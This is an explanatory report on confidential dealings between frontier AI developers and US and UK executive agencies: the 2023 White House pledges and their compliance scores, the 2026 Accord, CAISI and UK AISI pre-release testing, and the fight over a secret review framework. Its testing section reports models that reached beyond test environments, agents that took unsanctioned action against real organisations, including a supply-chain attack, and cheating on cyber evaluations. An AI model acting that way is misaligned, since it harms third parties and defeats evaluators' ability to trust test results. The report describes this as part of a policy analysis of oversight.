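# Confidential Agreements Between Frontier AI Developers and Executive Agencies

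## What are these arrangements, and in what sense do they bypass legislatures?

At the start of August 2026, the White House finished rules for government review of the most powerful AI models before release. Semafor reported that on August 4 officials briefed a handful of technology companies on the rules and told them the administration would not publish the text. Companies not invited to the briefing would have to decide whether to take part in a review whose terms they could not read.

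Those rules are part of a larger set of dealings since 2023 between frontier developers and executive agencies. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. An executive agency is a government body, distinct from legislatures and courts, that answers to a president or the government of the day. The developers have made promises at the White House, given unreleased models to government testers and sold models to the armed forces. Few of these dealings rest on a statute written for the purpose. The United States has used them the most. The United Kingdom also tests models by agreement with developers, while the European Union passed a statute, the AI Act, in 2024.

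### The parties

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the US government's unclassified testing of models. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the new name but keeps the old initials in places. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and looks for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no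 permanent head in November. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been informally required to report to a White House office.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cybersecurity policy. Trump brought it into AI review on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary process to give the government access to advanced models before release. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and others. ONCD has since taken a leading part. When a nonprofit group asked for the review records, ONCD replied on behalf of itself, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and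 the White House science office.

The Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys models for military work. The NSA is part of the department, which therefore both buys developers' models and examines them. It can also harm their business. In early 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued; the label bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

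The British counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It relies on agreements with developers because no British statute requires them to hand over a model before release.

### Three families of arrangement

The most visible arrangements are voluntary commitments, which are public promises companies make to a government without any statute requiring them or any penalty for breaking them. Fifteen companies made such promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The latest is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: internal controls,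 an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports.

In a testing agreement, a developer lets a government body examine a model, often before release ("pre-deployment testing"). CAISI's first two partners were OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers also supplied versions with weakened safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The August 2026 rules, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and called the 2026 review framework in later sections, also belong in this category, but they go beyond testing by giving officials a say in who can use a model first. Trump's order provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer passes a model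 to "trusted partners", the organisations cleared to use it early, and it has officials help choose those partners.

The remaining type of agreement is the national-security contract. The agency is the buyer, and the contract sets how it may use the model and the terms on which the developer will supply it. Official policy creates demand for these contracts. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, Trump told the national-security agencies to work with industry so that their staff have broad access to the most advanced models.

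| | Who signs | Does it bind? | Is the text public? | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledges | Company leaders, sometimes with the president | No legal penalty for breach | Yes | Partly; under the Accord, audit reports go to the company's own board |
| Testing agreements | A testing agency and one developer | Joining is voluntary; terms on secrecy and use may bind those who join | Varies; the 2026 review framework is unpublished | Only if the agency or the developer chooses |
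| National-security contracts | The Pentagon or another security agency and a developer | Yes, as a contract | Seldom in full | Rarely |

Trump's order makes government access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. A developer may therefore be free to decline a review and still be able, if it takes part, to stop officials from disclosing what they learn.

### Four kinds of secrecy

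An arrangement's existence, terms, participants or findings can be secret, and some of these can be public while others are not.

Secrecy is most complete when an agreement's existence is hidden, because nobody can ask about an agreement they have never heard of. Such secrecy is also nearly impossible to measure from outside. The existence of the 2026 review framework was never secret. Trump ordered it in a published document, and an official confirmed its completion. The order also mentions the classified test that determines which models are covered, so the public knows the test exists.

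The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records, subject to listed exemptions. ONCD then refused to release the key documents on the framework's terms, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of this material may well deserve protection. Publishing a benchmark for hacking ability could help the attackers it is meant to guard against, and the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation may contain classified information. But in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson also defended withholding unclassified material, arguing that the government has no duty to broadcast information just because it is not classified.

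Neither the administration nor a company has to disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, chose to mention it. Some companies have also read the rules in a preview, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left out open-source developers. This secrecy keeps voters ignorant and also gives the invited firms knowledge that their competitors lack.

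Test findings can stay confidential even when everything else about an arrangement is public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI published some reports voluntarily but had stopped by August 2026, prompting members of Congress to ask why. NIST's CAISI page still carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

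The arrangements are only partly confidential. The Accord and the names of its signers are public, and the White House has announced dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first review by a board committee by January 31, 2027. The auditors' findings go to that committee, and the Accord gives the public no right to see them.

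### Four senses of bypassing a legislature

Critics often say that these arrangements bypass Congress. This charge can mean at least four things, and the evidence for each is different.

The most serious charge is that no statute authorises the arrangement. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) states that the administration set up the review without legislation or legal authority of any kind. The group is the plaintiff in the FOIA case, and its claim goes further than the public record supports. Trump's order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute as the basis for the review. That leaves the legal basis unclear, but an agency may have a power that a president does not cite. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, refers more carefully to a lack of *explicit* statutory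 authority.

The missing statute is a grave defect if the review is not really voluntary, but a much smaller one if companies can decline without penalty, because a government needs little legal authority to ask a company for something and a good deal to demand it. In the order, Trump disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet in June his administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, and the Center for American Progress concludes that the system is now one of de facto licensing, in which a company needs approval in practice although no law requires it. From the other side of politics, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as having created an involuntary preapproval regime. It points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose early release appeared to reach only a small set of US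 companies at the government's request.

A milder complaint is that a general statute exists but does not cover the terms that matter. One example is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence authorisation and which became law in January 2021 (House Science Committee, 2026). Its drafters had no agreements on access to unreleased models to consider. Much of modern government works through broad grants of this kind, and an executive that stays within one is using authority the legislature gave it. Legislators may regret drafting the grant so loosely, but they are partly responsible for the result.

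An agreement may also bypass a legislature because nobody tells its members about it. Disclosure is largely separate from authorisation. An agency could sign an agreement under a precise statute and conceal it from every committee, or act on weak legal authority and brief the right committees in full. Legislators can also be told about agreements that are kept from the public, since they can receive classified material behind closed doors. TechRadar described Congress as being in the dark, along with everyone else, about the 2026 review framework.

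In the last, political sense, an arrangement may take the place of a bill, so that officials and companies settle by agreement what a legislature would otherwise have debated and voted on. There is some evidence that officials intended this. In a May 2025 speech about testing models for safety, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we're not going to regulate it" and promised to build up voluntary methods, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It is harder to establish whether the agreements have displaced any law, because nobody can know what Congress would have passed without them. The subject is still on the agenda, since the Congressional Research Service lists a bill, H.R. 6356, that would require certain models to be tested before deployment. A voluntary scheme can also serve as a draft for legislation as well as delay it, and the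 signatories of the Accord allowed that its steps might one day become law. In November 2026 voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports promises of wide oversight and a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill on frontier AI, to add disclosure and audit requirements.

The claim that these agreements bypass legislatures needs two qualifications. First, some of what is bypassed is agency procedure. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" that operates outside formal rulemaking, in which agencies use powers granted by Congress to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it. Skipping rulemaking deprives the public of notice and a chance to object, which is a separate loss from the lack of a vote in Congress. Second, the British government normally commands a majority in the House of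 Commons, so ministers who rely on agreements are usually forgoing a statute they could have passed rather than avoiding a hostile legislature.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or affect others, which is different from the power to make them. A developer has the power to release a model that makes other people's computers more or less secure. Having that power does not settle whether the developer has the right to make the decision alone, or whether a private conversation with an official strengthens its claim to that right.

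People who argue about the legitimacy of these arrangements often mean different things by it. An official has legal authority if the law permits the action. Democratic authorisation also requires that the people affected, or their elected representatives, have chosen to let the matter be decided this way. Accountability requires that someone outside the arrangement can demand reasons afterwards and impose a consequence if the reasons are bad. Legitimacy can also refer to good results. A CAISI test that leads a developer to repair a dangerous flaw does some good whether or not a statute authorises it, but that good result does not show who was entitled to make the decision. A military contract can be lawful even if nobody outside the Pentagon can question its terms.

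Democratic authorisation is the most contested of these, because presidents, like legislators, are elected. Some theories of legitimacy hold that Trump's signature on the Accord or on Executive Order 14409 carries the public's consent. Others hold that an election confers only the powers that law attaches to the office, and that new powers over an industry must come from the legislature. Theories also differ on whether good results can make up for a lack of consent.

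The companies have not claimed that dealing with the executive is enough. OpenAI welcomed the order when Trump signed it, but its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions", with broad input, to support accountability and public trust. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence need a public explanation and are not getting one.

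Government involvement could give the public a say in what frontier developers do. It could also leave the decisions with a few company executives, while official secrecy makes those decisions harder to see. The central question is which of these happens when a company and an executive agency reach terms in private.

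## What have companies promised the White House?

The companies' promises are public, but it is much harder to find out whether they have kept them. This was the main weakness of the commitments companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, and the Accord of 2026 has the same weakness.

### The 2023 commitments

In May 2023 President Biden met AI executives and pressed them on their responsibilities, as the law firm WilmerHale recounts in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). On July 21 his administration announced a common list of commitments it had negotiated with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, brought in eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in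 July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI never publicly signed, and it is unclear whether the White House ever asked it to, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

The table lists the eight commitments. Its last column gives the average score that the companies later earned on each in a compliance study by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

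| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To test models by simulating attacks and misuse, with both inside and outside testers | 35% |
| Information sharing | To tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
| Model-weight security | To protect unreleased models from theft, including theft by insiders | 23% |
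| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Provenance | To mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish each model's capabilities, limits and safety evaluations | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To study harms such as bias, and to protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and to help people learn about AI | 35% |

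Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. Companies made a separate commitment to protect them because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without its developer's controls.

In July the companies limited most of their promises to future models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Most of the promises therefore didn't apply to a company's next model if it was less powerful than the best existing ones. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. It also recognised that firms' responsibilities vary with their role in developing AI, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

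Neither version had an end date. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Biden said he would pursue bipartisan legislation.

After Trump's election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the promises they had made at President Biden's request. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or using AI responsibly, and IBM also warned against mandatory third-party audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

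PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. The companies' pledges were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid them. By their own terms, they still stand. But the administration that had extracted them had left office, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had predicted to FedScoop that federal pressure on the companies would fall. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals expected companies to keep investing in most of the same work. If he was right, the pledges may never have mattered much.

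### Did the companies keep them?

Wang and colleagues wrote the most thorough study of compliance. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

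The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, although it had also had the least time. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

Model-weight security was the weakest area, though the paper gives its average score as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which is listed among the companies that scored zero in the introduction but has full marks in the detailed table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the three security indicators.

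That finding is about what companies published, and may not reflect how secure they are. A zero in the study means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. A company with excellent defences might keep quiet about them to avoid helping thieves, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies may also lack the authority to disclose what they have told a government, so one that regularly briefed officials in confidence could still have scored zero. The researchers credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the next section describes.

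The scores can also make companies look better than they are. Fourteen companies got full scores for provenance, in many cases because they made no audio or image models and so had no such output to mark. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when something else the company did worked against the same goal. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

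None of this shows that the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023, but the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, outscored every other company, but they too may already have been doing such work. Measuring the pledges' effect would require knowing what each company would have done without them, and the White House had set up no monitoring that might have helped.

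Companies' own accounts of their compliance were not good evidence of it. Salesforce counted its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, towards the commitment on third-party reporting without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta claimed to have shared information by publishing material about its models, which Wang and colleagues had already counted as public reporting. A year before the Accord, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show completion and require regular public reports.

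### The Accord of September 2026

On September 29 Trump posted the Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers. The internal controls monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Preventing such intrusions had become urgent because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

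The external auditor or evaluator and the board committee must both be independent. The committee must make sure the company deals with whatever the internal team or the auditor finds. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

This document is narrower than the 2023 list, with no promises on watermarking, bias or public reporting. It goes further on corporate governance, since a named group of directors would have to hear from an outsider about whether the company's safety controls work.

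The signatories have also changed since 2023. Musk's company, which stayed out then, has now signed. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the first seven companies to sign in 2023, did not, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House lunch. Hindustan Times also lists Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir among those who attended without signing, and Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella all* adds the heads of Palo Alto Networks and Broadcom. Most of the companies that did not sign are better known for chips, software or security than for frontier models. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters most, because both develop models and run much of the computing infrastructure other developers depend on.

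This time a company seems to have approached the White House, rather than the other way around as in 2023. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and the two discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and sent a draft to other executives.

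Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Politico's unnamed sources called Zuckerberg the Accord's chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg has publicly called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on.

House Speaker Johnson joined Trump at the September 29 meeting, so he was present both when the idea for the Accord came up and when the companies agreed to it. Congress itself had no part in the Accord, and neither chamber voted on it. A Speaker has great influence over which bills reach a vote, but he cannot commit the House to a policy by attending a meeting.

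### The December meeting and the gaps in the text

The Accord set no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force set some on December 3, when it met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to the White House statement that CNA reported, each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. The companies are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, which is also their target date for the first board review.

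Oddly, each company should have an auditor under contract a month before it has to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. Its board committee may then hold its first meeting to review compliance on or before the day those standards are due. At that point the committee could confirm that the company has made appointments and written procedures, but it could hardly establish that the controls catch a dangerous model.

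The auditor's task is not settled either. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, while under the December statement the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do the first job without testing a model, by checking that the company follows its own procedures. The second would seem to require access to the models and people who know how to test them.

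The Accord also does not settle who may do the work. Business Standard notes that it provides for no common or government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor. "Independent" could mean an auditor that has no other business with the company, or merely one that is not on its staff. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but they apply accounting standards that their clients did not write, and regulators can punish them for bad work. The Accord has neither safeguard, although the signatories' regular meetings may eventually produce common standards.

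The findings go only to the board committee, so a company could satisfy all four layers without outsiders learning anything about its models, or even who had audited them. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) had already noted this problem in that year's pledges, which called for third-party oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

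Trump told reporters that he would name someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He named no members that day and did not explain how the committee would work. Officials have some influence because they can call the companies to a meeting and announce dates, as they did in December, but they have no power under the Accord to penalise a company that misses a date.

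### A first draft of the law, or a way to avoid one?

Supporters can point out that the signing came less than two weeks after the state dinner, and that rivals who disagree sharply about the dangers of AI agreed to the same four steps. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. The signatories also wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps" into laws or regulations.

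If six companies spend a year working with outside auditors, legislators will know more about what audits cost and what they can find, and the companies will have less reason to claim that audits are impossible. A later section covers bills that would require audits.

Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told AP that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on companies to police themselves after the recent hacking incidents. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had promised them before, so the Accord improves safety less than the ceremony implied.

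The earlier pledges give the critics some support. In a 2023 commentary, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. In 2026 the companies were taking another first step, and their language about law had weakened from commitments that would last "until" regulations arrived to regulation that "may make sense" over time. The change of president explains much of that, so it would be unfair to blame the pledges alone for the lack of a law.

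Events just before the Accord provide more direct evidence. During the summer, administration officials considered creating a self-regulatory body to test advanced models for security risks before release. Its model was FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the idea, while Zuckerberg told Trump in mid-August that he opposed it, according to a Politico report that Al Bayan summarises in *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Sacks proposed a looser voluntary body instead, with Musk's support. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk raised concerns with Trump about one plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it.

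Within weeks all three had signed the Accord, which two of them had reportedly shaped. This shows that there were options in September besides a pledge or nothing, and that some of the signatories had worked against a stronger plan, under which companies would not have hired their own examiners. It does not prove that the two wrote the Accord to defeat that plan.

The evidence that the Accord displaced a *statute* is weaker. On the day of the signing Trump repeated that he would never stifle the technology, and he had dismissed calls for regulation well before that. He already opposed new rules, so he did not need an industry pledge as a reason to refuse them. The Accord may have more influence on undecided members of Congress, and the majorities that Democrats won in November will soon be able to take up its offer of codification. Whether the six companies then support a bill that makes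 their four steps compulsory will be good evidence of what they meant by that offer. Amodei, at least, did not rule out further measures. He called the Accord only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion.

### Can anyone enforce a public promise?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a company can also break the law by misleading the public, even about something it had no duty to do. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material (likely to affect their choices).

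The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It also brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a former programme for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but a firm that publicly claimed to follow the programme's principles had to follow them. The Privacy Shield cases are the best precedent for treating a White House pledge as enforceable.

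Privacy Shield is an imperfect comparison. It had detailed written principles, and its designers built it with FTC enforcement in mind. Most of the 2023 commitments are far vaguer. Wang and colleagues had to invent their own criteria for whether a company was "protecting children" or "advancing privacy", and a company's lawyers would exploit that in court. The companies also made their promises to the White House, so the FTC would have to show that the promises reached consumers and mattered to them. That is easier if a company repeats them in its marketing. Failing to keep a promise about the future also doesn't by itself make the promise deceptive. The case is stronger if the company never intended to keep its word, or kept claiming to comply after it had stopped.

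The Accord is a better candidate in one respect, because some of its steps are matters of fact, such as whether a company has an external auditor on December 31. If one of the six companies told business customers in February that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, when none had, the FTC would have a fairly conventional deception case. A company that hired a lenient auditor, received a mild report and published nothing would probably have kept every promise it made. The law is unsettled on the case in between, where a company misses the deadline and keeps quiet about it.

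This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to be vague or silent about their safety work, because a company that describes it precisely in public is more exposed to a claim of deception than a rival that doesn't. A legal duty to report would remove the rival's advantage, since silence would also be a breach.

Enforcement also depends on whether officials choose to act. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, and the president, who signed the Accord, appoints the FTC's commissioners. State attorneys general do not answer to him and can act under their own consumer-protection laws. They and the FTC can usually demand internal documents in an investigation. This may be the most useful part of consumer-protection law here, because investigators could obtain the audit reports that the Accord sends only to the board.

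## What happens when a government tests a model before release?

Under the Accord, each company hires the auditor that examines it. Government testers don't work for the developers, and some can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack. But they see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the developer decides what to do about what they find.

### The agreement

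CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It planned to give both companies feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models" and to work closely with UK AISI, according to the announcement quoted by longform.social. Under President Trump, it renegotiated both agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The renegotiated terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

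The stated aims have shifted since 2024. NIST now describes the agreements as a way to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and help officials understand "the state of international AI competition". Outsiders cannot check how far the terms changed, because no text of any of the five agreements appears to be public. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. NIST's announcement is available but only summarises the agreements.

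The British government publishes more. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* gives UK AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models for 36 months. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is looser. The two sides agree to work together on understanding and reducing security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI.

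Neither memorandum is legally binding, so Google could withhold its next model without breaking the law. The OpenAI memorandum does not affect any binding agreements between the parties, so there may be separate contracts, for example on confidentiality, that the public has not seen.

British ministers have shown little interest in giving UK AISI a statutory power to demand models. When a parliamentarian asked about this in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). That answer does not cover models that are not yet in use. CAISI also has no power to demand models, but the European Commission can demand access to some under the AI Act.

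### Access to the model

Developers train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests, and they often add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block misuse. These safeguards make it harder for a tester to find out what a model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.

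Testers also examine a model's safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes deep access to their systems in 2025 so that government specialists could look for ways to defeat the safeguards. Such tests measure how hard a safeguard is to defeat. They complement capability tests, which measure how much damage could follow if someone succeeded.

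The developer decides which version to hand over and when. Companies keep training a model until shortly before release, so a test on an early snapshot may understate what the finished model can do. A late test avoids this problem but leaves the developer less time to fix anything.

Developers have good reason to care who holds a model without its safeguards. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed on its *Blog* that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. UK AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and described what work remains.

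### The evaluation

Once the testers have the model, they choose the tests. To assess cyber risk, they often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. They also build cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps.

Biological and chemical risks are harder to test because nobody can safely let a model help make a weapon and see whether it works, so testers rely on indirect measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical and safety report the company publishes with a major model) describes how experts probed a version without its usual safeguards. Anthropic also ran an "uplift trial" with biology PhD graduates to estimate how much more people can do with the model than without it. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but found it hard to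 be confident either way about known ones.

Classified knowledge is probably most useful for judgements like these. A company can ask outside scientists whether a model's answer seems useful for making a weapon. A government specialist may also know which steps past weapons programmes failed at, and can judge whether the model helps with those. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes.

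Officials outside CAISI can see results that the public cannot, and the developer may not see everything either. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share the new classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers.

Even a complete set of scores needs careful reading. UK AISI found in 2026 that an agent's measured capability changed when it was allowed to use more computing power. It also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may get credit for a task it did not do in the intended way, so testers have to inspect its work as well as its score.

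### Feedback and the decision to release

The clearest public evidence that testing changes products dates from 2025. According to NIST (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic described "concrete security improvements" they had made because of CAISI's research and evaluations with UK AISI.

This shows that the testers found real problems and that the companies fixed at least some of them, but not how often companies follow advice. The accounts of the fixes came from the companies, which have little reason to publicise advice they rejected. Measuring the testers' influence would require a list of their recommendations and the developer's response to each.

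The developer then decides whether to release the model. No public evidence indicates that the agreements give CAISI or UK AISI a veto, and NIST calls the product improvements voluntary. A company may follow a safety policy, but one that it wrote and can revise. The later review under Executive Order 14409, which the next section examines, may put more pressure on this decision.

### What gets published

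CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, but NIST did not name the models tested. The public can find only a few reports from before that date. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly published pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI later published evaluations of Chinese models, including evaluations of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a Chinese model from Moonshot AI.

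That makes at least five public reports. NIST may have left the three on Chinese models out of its total, since it was counting evaluations under its agreements with developers. If there are no other public reports, the published share was at most about one in eight, and possibly as low as one in twenty. A proper count would require a list of evaluations from CAISI, though the list could leave out the findings.

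In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science director. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers.

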